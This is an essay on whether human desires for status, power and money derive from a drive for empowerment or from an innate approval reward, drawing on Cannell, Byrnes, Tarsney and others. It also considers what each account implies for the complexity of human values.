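We can extend the example to status and money. A respected person can get many people to act by asking, and a rich person can pay strangers to act. Status, money and allies would then all be ways of gaining control.

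Admiration is the part of status that a drive for control explains least well. If a man in another country thinks highly of Ruth but will never do anything for her, his respect adds nothing to what she can bring about. Fame after death is even harder to explain this way, since Klyubin and colleagues set the empowerment of a dead agent at zero. Hobbes had trouble with posthumous fame for the same reason.

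The formula also gives no direct reason to prefer admiration to contempt. A boy who can make his teacher either smile or frown has one bit of control over her face, while a boy she admires whatever he does has none. A defender could reply that the teacher may keep the first boy in at break if he annoys her, so he has more control over a longer period if he pleases her. This reply works when approval leads to later help or freedom, but it doesn't explain why people would want the approval of strangers they will never meet again.

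### Cannell's derivation

Klyubin and colleagues used status and money mainly as illustrations. In his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, made the stronger claim that much of human motivation comes from empowerment. He wanted to show that a powerful AI could help people by increasing their control over the future, without first learning everything they value.

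Cannell starts from the fact that reproduction is too far off for an infant's brain to plan for. Control over the future is a nearer goal, and it helps with whatever comes later. He thinks selection therefore gave people something like a drive for empowerment, which leads directly to the desires for power and knowledge, since a person cannot steer events until she can predict what her actions will do. He explains curiosity by pointing out that newborns cannot control their own limbs, so they have to begin by exploring. He explains the desire for status by noting that much of what happens to us depends on other people, so anyone who wants to control the future has to influence them.

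In later discussions, Cannell described how a child might come to want status without an innate drive for it. A baby learns to move her arm because she can control its position. Her parents' beliefs are like the arm's position in that they affect what happens to her and she can't observe them directly, so the same learning process leads her to try to control them too. As she grows up, she comes to want status because it is a good sign of how much influence she has over what other people believe and do.

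Curiosity is harder to derive from a drive for control than this suggests, because the two can conflict. *From Curiosity to Competence* describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an artificial agent that seeks novelty gets stuck watching random static, which is always new but which it can never control. Cannell recognises the conflict and answers that intelligent agents first look for surprises and later use what they have learned to prevent them. That may be how curiosity is usually useful, but people also enjoy astronomy without expecting to control stars or galaxies.

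Cannell argues that sexual attraction must be separate from the drive for control, because an organism that wanted only empowerment would never mate. He also makes an exception for empathy, love and altruism, which tie people's interests to those of their families and allies. Much of what people want from their friends therefore doesn't derive from a drive for control. On his account, Ruth's wish for votes on a hospital committee does derive from that drive, but her affection for a colleague who would never take her side does not.

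Cannell also noticed that the formula implies that anyone with an internet connection is rich. Some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give that person control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and the formula includes every possible sequence, even those no one could work out. He suggests counting only the futures that a person is likely to be able to reach. This seems right, but it means we cannot measure someone's empowerment without knowing what she knows and how well she can plan.

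### Useful for almost any goal

Cannell's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same means, because some things help with nearly any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known statement of it in 2012. For example, a composer, a missionary and a mother with a sick child have different goals, but money and influential friends could help each of them.

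Tarsney (2025) gives a precise version of this derivation in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He treats power as the range of lotteries (sets of chances of different outcomes) that an agent can bring about. He represents our ignorance of what she wants by choosing her utilities at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, she is more likely to choose it. If it widens her range in every direction, she is almost certain to choose it, and would accept some loss or risk to get it. Money comes close to doing this. Free information can't reduce her range, because she can always ignore it. This gives some support to Cannell's derivation of the desire for knowledge.

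The result doesn't apply to most real choices, because they open some possibilities and close others. We can adapt Tarsney's proof to a hospital that will choose among four job candidates by lot. Ruth can have either the power to strike out one candidate, which leaves the other three with equal chances, or the power to raise one candidate's chance to a half, which leaves the others with a sixth each. Which power she should prefer depends on what she thinks of the candidates.

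| | Strike out one | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result if only one candidate would be bad | 100% | 83% |
| Chance of a good result if only one candidate would be good | 33% | 50% |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

Tarsney uses a choice of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The empowerment formula ranks every position, so it must sometimes fail. Here, it ranks the first power higher even when Ruth cares only about getting one particular candidate appointed.

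This matters less to an agent with a good chance of controlling almost everything, since near-absolute power is useful for nearly any goal. People are not usually in that position. Tarsney says that in a world like ours, pursuing power carries risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet, private life.

He also gives an example in which power is not competitive. A group of friends ordering a pizza all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them asked for something else, the others would agree. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. If people wanted status only for the control it brings, they might want to outrank people who disagree with them, but they should have no wish to outrank friends who always give way.

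A person may not pursue something even if it would help with nearly all of her goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing. Thorstad and Tarsney are both writing about predictions that AI systems will seek power, but the point applies equally to Ruth. The headship might help with most of what she wants and still take away her evenings with her children.

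Instrumental convergence is also poor evidence that people have a *drive* for power, since anyone who sees that power helps them get other things they want will seek it even without such a drive. A man who cared only about music would still want enough money for a piano and enough influence over his neighbours to be allowed to play it. To show that people have a drive for control, we need cases where they seek it when it will not help them with anything else, or before they could have learned what it is good for.

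### Players who keep their options open

Researchers have looked for such a drive in computer games, where they can calculate how many options each move leaves. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements and combine them to make new objects, which they can combine in turn, up to a total of 720. Their choices suggested that they favoured combinations likely to produce objects with many further uses, rather than just trying things at random.

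This is good evidence that people consider which moves keep their options open. But the point of the game is to make objects, and an object with many uses helps a player make more of them. Someone who didn't value options for their own sake would therefore choose in much the same way. One test would be to give Brändle and colleagues' players one last move. Anyone who still preferred the object with many uses, knowing they would never use it, would seem to want the options themselves.

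Other studies of games have mixed results. Among children and adults exploring an open-ended game world, those who made more progress also tended to have more empowerment, which kept rising after the variety of what they encountered had levelled off. But better players would have more control whatever their motives. Cannell argues that measures such as empowerment describe people's play more accurately than the official score does. He has also acknowledged that in some data from Atari games and Minecraft, how much players were learning fitted their behaviour better than empowerment did. He thought this might be because of how the researchers estimated empowerment.

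None of these games tests whether the desire for status comes from a desire for control, since the players had nobody to impress. The experiments on decision rights are more relevant, but they raise a difficulty for the formula. It counts one bit of control the same whether Ruth gains it by directing a colleague or by stopping him from interfering with her. Yet Lammers and colleagues found that gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not. People seem to care about what kind of control they have, as well as how much.

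### Giving up options for approval

If people wanted status only for the control it brings, we would not expect them to give up more control than they gain from it. Some people seem to do this. In an experiment by Huberman and colleagues, students gave up a little expected money for applause from people who would do nothing further for them. Similarly, a young man may choose the career his parents admire over one that pays better and gives him more freedom. If his parents live abroad and have no inheritance to give him, their good opinion adds little to his control.

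Cannell could reply that people learn to want approval by association because it so often brings help and freedom, as Mill's miser learned to want money. This would save the claim that the desire for approval came from a desire for control. But approval would then be a terminal value, and offering the young man more control instead would not give him what he wants.

People also give up options because they want to do something with them. Researchers built a computer co-pilot to help people play LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and had it give some weight to the player's empowerment. When they set the weight too high, the co-pilot overrode the player and hovered, since a craft in the air can still go in many directions. Cannell answered that hovering gives control only over the next few seconds. If the craft could run out of fuel and its pilot had years of work to do on the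 ground, landing would leave her with more options over her lifetime.

The answer works for the spacecraft, but not for a retired woman who spends her savings on a voyage she has always wanted to make. She has fewer options afterward and does not regret it. Cannell grants that people give up long-term control for short-term pleasures, and claims only that empowerment approximates the long-term part of what they want. Empowerment therefore explains the habit of saving better than it explains what people save for.

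### The cost of the calculation

Long-term control is also the hardest kind to calculate. An agent with five possible actions has 25 sequences to consider over two steps and nearly ten million over ten. If it chose one action a day for a year, the number of sequences would have 256 digits. A simple formula gives the answer on an empty grid, but no such formula exists for a village of people with their own plans. In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues call empowerment "computationally expensive" even in video games and propose a faster way to estimate it.

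Cannell agrees that nobody could calculate future control exactly over a long period, and says that brains must approximate it. Many other theories of behaviour also rely on approximation. A dog, for example, catches a ball without solving the equations of motion. But the kind of approximation matters a great deal here. A brain might roughly estimate its future control and seek whatever raises the estimate. Or it might have several simpler drives, such as fear of heights, enjoyment of novelty and pleasure in being admired, which together tend to keep a person's options open.

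In the first case, status derives from a drive for control. In the second, people have an innate drive for status, and control is part of its evolutionary function. A supporter and a critic of the empowerment theory could both say that people "act as if" they were maximising empowerment, but the supporter would mean the first and the critic the second.

### Which drive comes first?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain and AI safety, defended the second view in a long exchange with Cannell. He thinks that people have an innate drive for status, which he later tried to explain by a wish for approval, and that the drive for status leads them to want control. A girl who wants her classmates to admire her soon finds that money, skills and influence help, so she starts to want those too. Byrnes added that almost any other drive would also lead people to want control. This argument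 uses instrumental convergence to explain why people want control.

Byrnes mainly argues that infants cannot work out which actions will increase their control over the future, and that even adults often increase it without knowing how. For example, others may take care not to cross a man with a quick temper. His temper gives him more control, but he did not become angry for that reason, and he may never notice the connection. Byrnes thinks status is similar. He also mentions that other animals, including a bird called the Arabian babbler, compete for status.

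Cannell replied that a theory which starts with status explains too little. A drive for control would explain the pursuit of status, and also play, how people approach unfamiliar games and how quickly they learn the value of money. A drive for status does not explain why a child alone in her room will flick a light switch on and off for ten minutes. Byrnes would attribute much of this to curiosity, and he argued that a curious agent would discover the uses of control on its own. Cannell therefore needs fewer drives, but has to explain more behavior with the one he starts with.

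Cannell and Byrnes disagree less than this suggests. Both think people learn to want money from what it does for them. Cannell accepted that selection had produced various approximations to empowerment, and mostly agreed when Byrnes described curiosity and fun as such approximations. But he still maintained that children learn to want status very early and are not born wanting it.

Byrnes also observed that sociopaths, autistic people and others differ greatly in the strength of their social motives, though every group includes capable people. If the wish for status came from a general ability to learn what gives control, we might expect equally capable people to acquire it to a similar degree. The observation somewhat favours a separate drive, but it is not decisive, because Cannell's account requires a child to understand what other people believe, and people may differ in that as well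 as in what they find rewarding.

Byrnes seems to have the better case on admiration and Cannell on money. A wish for admiration easily leads to a wish for control, but a wish for control would lead people to want only the kinds of admiration that are useful. This shows only that one want could produce the other. A more direct test would let very young children choose between an adult who fetches whatever the child points at but never smiles and one who greets the child warmly but fetches nothing. Cannell's theory predicts that children will prefer the first. If they prefer the second, he could still say that they have already learned to associate smiles with help, so the experimenters would need to check whether the preference weakens as the children learn that this adult's smiles don't lead to help.

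## The attempt to derive status from the wish for approval

Byrnes argues that an innate drive lies behind the desire for status. His argument relies on a standard theory of how animals and computer programs learn from reward. Under this theory, a child who has learned to like smiles because they bring help should slowly lose interest in the smiles of an adult who never helps, while a child with an innate liking for smiles should not.

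### Reward and learned value

The theory separates rewards from values. A reward is an event that the learner finds good without having to learn to, such as the taste of sugar. The value of a situation is the learner's estimate of how much reward it leads to, and this estimate changes with experience. The temporal-difference rule revises it each time the learner moves from one situation, s, to the next, s′:

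new V(s) = old V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − old V(s)].

Here r is the reward that arrives on the way. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is positive if the outcome was better than the learner expected and negative if it was worse. Brain cells that release dopamine seem to signal something similar. They normally fire between one and eight times a second, but they fire in rapid bursts after a pleasant surprise and briefly stop after a disappointment.

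Suppose praise always leads to a benefit worth 1, after which nothing else of value happens. With a learning rate of one half, a child who starts with no interest in praise values it at 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and eventually 1. Anything that regularly leads to praise then gains value too, through V(s′). If the benefit stops, the value of praise falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over the next three occasions. But if praise also carries an innate reward of 0.4, its value falls from 1.4 and never drops below 0.4.

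| Times praised since the benefit stopped | Value if the liking is purely learned | Value if praise also carries an innate reward of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.4 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Three | 0.125 | 0.525 |
| Many | close to 0 | close to 0.4 |

A purely learned value should therefore fade unless something else sustains it. If so, Allport was wrong to think that a learned want can last indefinitely by itself. His rich banker would keep longing for the sea only if going there still rewarded him, or if he went too rarely to find out that it didn't.

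A learned want may also last for other reasons. Learning may be slow. With a learning rate of 1 per cent, a compliment would keep about 60 per cent of its value after fifty compliments that led to no benefit. The benefits of praise also rarely stop altogether. If one compliment in four still leads to a benefit worth 1, the value of a compliment will average about 0.25 for as long as that continues. Ruth has received thousands of compliments, and some of them led to benefits, so her continued enjoyment of them is weak evidence that the want is unlearned.

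### From two drives to one reward

In *Social status part 2/2* (2024), Byrnes illustrates how innate and learned motives can produce the same behaviour. People avoid playing with loaded guns because they have learned what guns do, and they avoid large harmless spiders because of an innate reaction. They keep away from cliff edges both because they know what a fall would do and because they have an innate fear of heights.

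He proposed that two innate drives make people want to lead others. The drive to feel liked or admired roughly corresponds to prestige, and the drive to feel feared roughly corresponds to dominance. He did not think people have an innate drive to lead. Leading is also useful whatever one wants, because the leader gets to choose the restaurant and the topic of conversation.

Byrnes's evidence for the drive to feel admired was that it appears early in life and in every culture, that its strength varies between people, and that hardly anyone can stop caring what others think, even when nothing depends on it. One reader objected that he was arguing the desire is innate both because it is universal and because it varies. Byrnes answered that it exists in all cultures but varies within each of them, as hunger does. His answer is consistent, but it does not address the reader's other point, that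 babies depend entirely on other people and so have ample opportunity to learn early how much other people's goodwill matters.

Byrnes also considered sociopaths, who seem to lack the drive. The psychologist Martha Stout regards appeals for pity as the best clue that someone is a sociopath. Pity is a good way to get favours, but it is nearly the opposite of admiration, which may be why most people avoid asking for it. If they wanted admiration only for the favours it brings, more of them should be willing to seek pity instead. The argument is clever, but it rests mainly on clinical anecdotes.

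In 2025 Byrnes added a more general argument. He thinks people want to do something only if an innate reward regularly follows it within about a second, or if they are consciously thinking of something else it will bring. When a colleague compliments Ruth, she isn't usually thinking about help she may need in ten years. So Byrnes concludes that feeling admired must itself bring an immediate reward.

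Under the temporal-difference rule, value can pass backwards along a chain of events, so the rule does not quite support his premise. But most of the value is lost over a long chain. If γ is 0.9 and each step takes a second, a benefit that arrives a minute later adds less than 0.2 per cent of its value to the compliment. A mother's smile could still gain value if a hug came straight after it, and so could a compliment that immediately made Ruth think of the promotion. Byrnes also told a reader that an innate reward, as he uses the term, can depend on learned bodily reactions such as physiological arousal. His argument gives some reason to think that admiration is rewarding when it is received, but it leaves open whether experience helps to make it so.

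Selection might favour such a reward even though a perfectly calculating person could do without it. Byrnes draws an analogy with people who cannot feel pain, who are often very careless even though they know that an injury will cause them trouble later. Someone who sought approval only after working out that it would be useful might likewise fail to think of it, or not bother to seek it.

Later in 2025 Byrnes stopped treating the drive to feel admired as a separate drive. He now thinks it is one effect of approval reward, an innate reward that a person gets when her friends, or people she looks up to, seem to feel good about her or what she is doing, with the opposite effect when they seem to feel bad about her. He thinks approval reward also explains why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those who matter to them. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds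 and ignore the customs of forty-year-olds. If he is right, Ruth wants status for its own sake, but the want is not basic, because it comes from the same reward as her wish to get credit and fit in.

Approval reward has more trouble explaining why people punish those who break norms. A reader pointed out that the first person to punish dishonesty could not have expected approval for it, because punishing dishonesty was not yet a recognised way to show that one valued honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment could begin with ordinary anger. Two sisters who want different dinners may get angry because each is blocking what the other wants. People learn from many such quarrels that anger shows what someone cares about. A woman can then impress an honest friend by getting angry at a liar. This is plausible, but it means that approval reward can explain punishment only in combination with another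 motive.

### How a brain might recognise approval

Genes cannot contain a description of Ruth's colleagues, and the parts of her brain that learn about them store the information as unlabeled patterns. Yet something innate must respond when one of those patterns means a colleague is pleased with her. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests how this could happen.

He thinks that the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region above it, can detect a few crude signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact. Suppose Ruth's boss turns to her and looks pleased. These signs switch on a signal that marks her current thoughts as about a person, and for a fraction of a second her brain stops attending to her own body. Ruth has learned to connect the idea of pleasure with feeling pleasure herself, so the idea sets off part of the response she has when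 she is pleased. Because the signal is on, the innate circuit treats that response as information about her boss's feelings instead of her own.

The effect depends on whether her brain classes the boss as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with him, which affects how alert and excited she becomes. As a rough formula,

reward = friend (+) or enemy (−) × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure.

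Byrnes previously thought we want admiration from people to the extent that we admire them. He changed his mind because a boss's approval can matter a lot to an employee who only mildly likes the boss. He also mentions his nine-year-old, who craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

The formula does not include admiration. According to Byrnes, people tend to look at us, turn towards us or speak to us when they are thinking about us, and the circuit responds most strongly at those moments. We therefore learn to want them to be pleased with us, not just pleased in general. He thinks the same circuit produces four kinds of reward.

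| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about us |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: we enjoy their pleasure | Approval: we enjoy their pleasure in us |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: we enjoy their distress | Provocation: we enjoy upsetting them |

This circuit is hypothetical. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the cells that would class people as friends or enemies, and scientists have very little data on the human hypothalamus. He says his confidence falls as the article goes on, and that its accounts of particular social instincts are "oversimplified at best". The revised version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still subtitled "a sketch". An experimenter could begin by finding brainstem cells that respond to faces and then testing, one group at a time, the cells they connect to. But most of this work would have to be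 done in animals, and Byrnes is not sure that rats and mice want admiration.

The theory also has to explain why approval matters when nobody else is there. Someone afraid of spiders may feel nervous just from hearing that one is behind her, because her brain has learned to associate certain ideas with spiders. Byrnes thinks that approval reward spreads in the same way, so that people get a faint version of it by imagining how they look to others. A boy whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when he puts on a pair alone in his room. Byrnes noticed that whenever someone important to him praised one of his essays, he wanted to reread it at once, and he suspects that he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. He guesses that some people turn to such thoughts 10,000 times a day.

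Imagined approval would help explain some cases that troubled earlier theories. Hobbes said that people take pleasure now in foreseeing fame after death, because whatever is pleasant to the senses is also pleasant to imagine. Approval reward would explain why praise is pleasant in the first place. And if imagining admirers is rewarding, they need never do anything for the person who imagines them. Byrnes adds that a person may feel uncomfortable about breaking a norm even if she is certain nobody will find out, just as she might stay nervous sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside.

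Imagined praise keeps its appeal even when nothing follows it. In Byrnes's account, this is because the brain learns associations between praise and what follows it mainly from what it perceives, and hardly revises them during a daydream. Real approval maintains these associations. We should therefore expect the pleasure of imagining approval to weaken in people who spend a very long time alone, which would be useful to check.

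Approval may also affect what people want to want. If a woman's friends admire solitary walks and look down on reading, Byrnes expects her to regard walking as her real desire and reading as a bad habit. She would see them the other way round if her friends were bookish. When Ruth wishes her craving for respect would go away, that wish may come partly from her colleagues' low opinion of people who crave respect.

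### Approval or prestige?

Some theorists treat prestige as the basic goal, and credit-seeking and norm-following as ways to get it. Byrnes compares this with his own theory, in which approval is the reward, by imagining that he has good news for Zoe. If prestige is his goal, he looks forward to her thinking more highly of him afterwards. In his own theory, he looks forward to her pleasure when he tells her, and her better opinion of him is a by-product. He prefers this theory but calls the dispute minor, because the two predict more or less the same behaviour.

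The wish for approval and the wish for prestige should lead to different choices when pleasing someone won't give them a lasting opinion of you. Suppose Zoe has a severe memory disorder and will forget the conversation within minutes. Telling her good news would do nothing for a person's prestige, but someone who wanted her approval would still enjoy it. Sympathy could confuse the result, since anyone who likes Zoe will want her to be happy, so the experimenter should offer to have a stranger deliver the news instead. People moved by approval should want to tell her themselves, while people moved only by sympathy or prestige should not mind who does it.

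The opposite case is someone who can gain long-term respect by annoying people now, such as a junior doctor who points out a consultant's mistake. Approval reward should make speaking up difficult, and Byrnes uses it to explain why powerful people end up surrounded by flatterers. But a doctor who speaks up may be imagining the consultant's later gratitude. Unless the theory limits how strong imagined approval can be, it can explain both speaking up and keeping quiet.

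Byrnes's account also combines status and inclusion, which psychologists often separate. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) define status as being respected and admired, and inclusion as being liked and accepted. Ruth's colleagues might always be delighted to see her but never ask her opinion about a prescription. She would then get plenty of approval reward but have little status. If she would gladly give up some of their affection for respect, she wants something that their pleasure in her company doesn't give her.

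Competition for rank is even harder to derive from the wish for approval. Everyone in a group can approve of everyone else, yet Anderson and Hildreth's students were happier when the others had less status. Byrnes admitted, when discussing an early version of his theory, that he was missing something about status competition. He has suggested that people may get used to the admiration they usually receive, so that only an increase feels good. That would explain why people want more than they had before, but not why they want more than others have.

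### What genes can specify

A theory by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner raises a more basic problem for the idea that a drive for status is innate. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner argues that genes cannot refer to ideas a person hasn't learned yet. He compares the problem to finding whatever represents trees in a trained artificial neural network. A person's idea of death probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain either, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. The same should apply to status, which is at least as abstract.

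Pope and Turner call their alternative shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, an AI research centre in Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile activating a person's reward centre. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to see the friend or to tell a joke. After enough repetitions, she has a lasting tendency, or "shard", to make similar choices in similar situations. Ruth might have a shard for seeking respect at the hospital but none for seeking it at her tennis club. Her desire for respect would then be several learned values instead of one.

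A critic replied to Turner that genes would not need to specify where an idea will form. For the idea of a tree, they could encode a few rough examples of trees, and the brain could later find the cells that responded most strongly to them. Byrnes's circuit works in a similar way. It uses eye contact and voices to detect moments of approval, so the genes don't have to specify an idea of status. His account is therefore compatible with much of shard theory. CHAI's example even begins with a smile that is already rewarding, and approval reward would explain why it is.

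Eli Tyre, who writes about AI safety, argues in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that evolution gave people an abstract idea of status as a goal. He was responding to the claim that evolution can only make people want things close to the senses, such as sweetness, and so could not have made them want descendants as such. Heterosexual men's tastes fit that claim, because a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile still finds her attractive. But Tyre says he could not write a list of sights and sounds that people want instead of status. The marks of status differ between cultures, people plan for decades to acquire it, and they seek it on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face.

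Tyre first presented this as good news for people who want to give AI systems particular goals. He later called the post badly written and kept only the narrower claim that evolution can instil an abstract goal in at least some circumstances.

He had already wondered whether he was defining status after the fact to fit what humans seek from one another. A reviewer developed this objection, arguing that if humans had evolved to seek something slightly different, we would have called that "status" instead. The reviewer added that learning that grooming is a mark of status in some primates had not given them any new desire for grooming.

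Tyre's claim that people seek status is not trivial if status means something specific, such as respect, admiration or voluntary deference, because people could have failed to want these things. It would be trivial if status meant whatever people seek from one another. Another participant raises a more damaging objection, which is that Tyre's examples show people using their understanding of the world to plan for status over many years, but don't show that they have one precise target. They may have several related wants, for praise, influence and attention, that usually lead to the same actions.

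Byrnes's reply to Tyre supports the same conclusion. He thinks approval reward starts with people who are physically present and then spreads to similar situations, including online ones, so it can resemble an abstract goal without being one. This reward depends on the overlap between the ideas "I am happy" and "you are happy", and nothing comparable would let the brain reward the spread of one's genes.

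Byrnes also mentions that people may become addicted to flattering digital friends, which could give them approval without status. We could use such a friend for the better-route test. If a program that seemed delighted with Ruth all day made her lose interest in the headship, she had probably wanted it for the approval. If she kept trying for it, she might want real standing among her colleagues, or her brain may never have accepted the program as a person.

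### How people judge their own rank

Anyone who wants status needs a way to tell how much she has. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* that evolution could have used any of several methods that worked equally well for our ancestors. For example, water always had the same smell and feel, so people could have evolved to recognise it by either. Which one they used would matter only if they later came across something that smelled like water but felt like something else.

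Hanson suggests that people judge their rank in the wider community by their absolute wealth. Before the industrial revolution, average wealth rarely differed much between societies for long, so a person with a lot of food and property was usually richer than most others. Nearly everyone in a rich country is now wealthy by past standards, so Hanson thinks they overestimate their rank. He uses this to explain why people in rich countries spend longer in education, take up more arts, argue more about politics, fight less and put off having children. He thinks these were all good strategies for people near the top.

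Hanson fitted the theory to trends he already knew about, and most of them have other explanations. One reader suggested that people fight less because they no longer risk starvation if they lose their property. Hanson later noted that his explanation of falling birth rates also requires that ancient kings received some signal to start having many children, and that people today do not receive it. The theory also fits poorly with the finding that Americans are happier when they earn more than others in their state. Hanson allows that people have better ways to judge their rank among associates, but this does not explain the finding, because most people in a state are strangers to one another.

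If Hanson is even partly right, money could make people feel high in status even if nobody admires them. It would satisfy the desire for status by mistake, as saccharin satisfies a desire for sugar. People could then enjoy being rich without having an innate drive for wealth or thinking about what they could buy.

### Fear, money and secret power

Approval reward does not explain why anyone would want to be feared. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a separate circuit that rewards an animal when another shows fear or submission, as a rat does when it rolls onto its back. Its evolutionary function would be to help the animal get food and mates without fighting. As first described, the circuit could also reward a person when she watches a friend give in to a bully who is threatening them both, so Byrnes suggests that it might shut off when she is frightened herself.

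Byrnes expects loneliness, play, love and lust to also have their own circuits, so a lonely person could want company without wanting praise. Approval reward may account for several social motives, but he does not claim that it explains all of them.

Byrnes's account includes no separate drive for wealth. In his account, people can learn to want money because it brings approval and because it buys other things. This explains why someone would want money for a conspicuous house, but not why a miser would want gold that he hides while dressing like a beggar. People can't admire him for money they don't know he has, and his neighbours would probably despise him if they found it.

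Power can be secret as well. An adviser might make all of a minister's decisions for years and enjoy it without telling anyone. Byrnes could say that the adviser imagines how impressed people would be if they knew, which is believable if he is proud of his work. That explanation is much less believable for a blackmailer who would be ashamed if anyone he respected found out. If he enjoys his control anyway, the pleasure must come from something other than approval, perhaps from his victims' fear or from getting his way.

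## What each answer does to the complexity of value thesis

Suppose a full description of what people value took 1,000 bits, divided into ten entries of 100 bits each, and nobody could work out any entry from the other nine. Four of the entries are status, power, resources and allies, and the other six are things like pleasure, truth and beauty. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how long a real entry would be, but we can use them to see how much each account of the four goods would shorten the description.

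| Why people want the four goods | Bits in the full description |
|---|---|
| Each is a separate basic value | 1,000 |
| They are only means to the other six | 600 |
| They all come from one innate drive, which is not among the six | 700 |
| They began as means and became ends | 1,000, unless we describe how people came to want them |

### Shorter lists

If all four are basic values, every entry stays on the list and the intrinsic complexity of human values is as high as Yudkowsky supposes. The list might still be compressible, because two drives that are separate in the brain can work in nearly the same way. For example, the circuits that Byrnes proposes for approval and for being feared both respond to signs of what another person feels, so someone who had described one could describe the other in fewer words.

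If status, power, alliances and resources are only means, we can delete them from the description of human values. Anyone who knew the six real ends and how the world works could work out that money and allies help to bring those ends about. The four would affect P(O | A) in the expected-utility formula but not U. The description would be 40 per cent shorter, but it would still contain six independent entries. Omitting status would do no harm, but mistakenly listing it as an end might.

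Replacing the four goods with a single innate drive saves 300 bits rather than 400, because the drive needs an entry of its own. If we also have to explain how each good comes from the drive, at 25 bits per explanation, the saving falls to 200 bits and the total is 800. The total would fall to 100 bits only if the same drive also produced the love of truth, beauty and everything else on the list. Cannell's drive for empowerment comes closest to this, but he makes exceptions for sex and love. Byrnes claimed only that approval reward explains some of our social motives.

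Even a partial reduction would weaken Yudkowsky's counting argument, which assumes that human values are like a file chosen at random. Fewer than one in 2²⁹⁹ random files of 1,000 bits can be produced by a program of 700 bits or fewer. If someone derived the four goods from one drive, human values would clearly not be like a random file, and the counting argument would be no reason to expect the other six to resist reduction. But people try to reduce these four together because they already look alike, so success with them would tell us little about whether beauty can be reduced.

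A shorter description can also be more fragile. One wrong letter in a plain text file spoils one word, but one wrong bit in a compressed file can garble everything after it. Similarly, suppose the desires for all four goods come from a wish for approval, and someone describing that wish mistakenly writes "being smiled at". The error would affect all four desires. If each desire were described separately, a mistake about status might leave the description of alliances intact.

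If the four goods began as means and became ends, a list of someone's present wants is as long as it would be if those goods had been ends from the start. Respect can't be left off Ruth's list as a mere means, because she now wants it for itself, whatever first led her to want it. A description might be shorter only if it described how she learned her wants rather than the wants themselves.

### Simple drives and detailed wants

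If a few innate drives and a learning rule can produce an adult's ambition to run a pharmacy, a description of the drives and the rule might seem to be enough. A viewer of a recorded talk, *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*, raised this as a possible objection to the complexity of value thesis. The viewer reasoned that the genome is small, so whatever people can't learn from their surroundings might amount to tens or hundreds of things about as complicated as a rough face detector. The reply was that it would take an essay or several to answer whether this contradicts the thesis.

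Part of the answer is that experience also has a length. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then, apart from a small constant,

K(values) ≤ K(drives) + K(learning rule) + K(experience).

The first two terms may be small, but the third includes everything a person has seen, heard and read. So the formula doesn't guarantee that her values have a short description.

Suppose a town has 1,000 activities that people could admire, and accidents of history have determined whether they admire each one. A child with a drive for approval will learn to want whatever the town admires. The drive might take 100 bits to describe, but it could lead to any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of ambitions, and specifying which one takes up to another 1,000 bits. In reality, some of these choices have practical reasons. Most hunting societies admire good hunters, for example, because hunters feed people. Such reasons would make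 the description shorter, but they would not explain why one profession awards gowns and another awards plaques.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) similarly suggests that values in general are mainly concepts people learn through language, which become attached to simple rewards, though it warns that this is speculation well ahead of the science. If this is right, much of the detail in what people value comes from the conversations and books of their culture. A single drive would then explain why people care about honour, but not what their society counts as honourable.

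Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, has said that one description of human values fits in the human genome, which he puts at about four gigabytes. That figure is too high, since three billion letters at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes, and most of those letters have little to do with wants. But even a small part of 750 megabytes could hold far more than a few simple rules. The genome also doesn't contain the culture a child grows up in, so it can't by itself fully describe what she will want as an adult.

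### Pointing to the detail

An instruction such as "help Ruth get what her colleagues admire" is short because her colleagues supply the detail. Similarly, a library's shelf mark can identify a book of a million letters in about twenty characters because it refers to a copy on the shelf. The shelf mark would be useless if the library burned down, and the instruction would be useless without the colleagues.

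Whether such an instruction counts against the thesis depends on whether a description must be complete in itself. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that cannot learn more by observing people, so its description would have to contain the detail. If the machine may observe people, a much shorter instruction could be enough, but Yudkowsky's thesis leaves such indirect instructions aside. A short innate drive for approval, a very long list of human values and a short instruction to study people are therefore compatible with one another.

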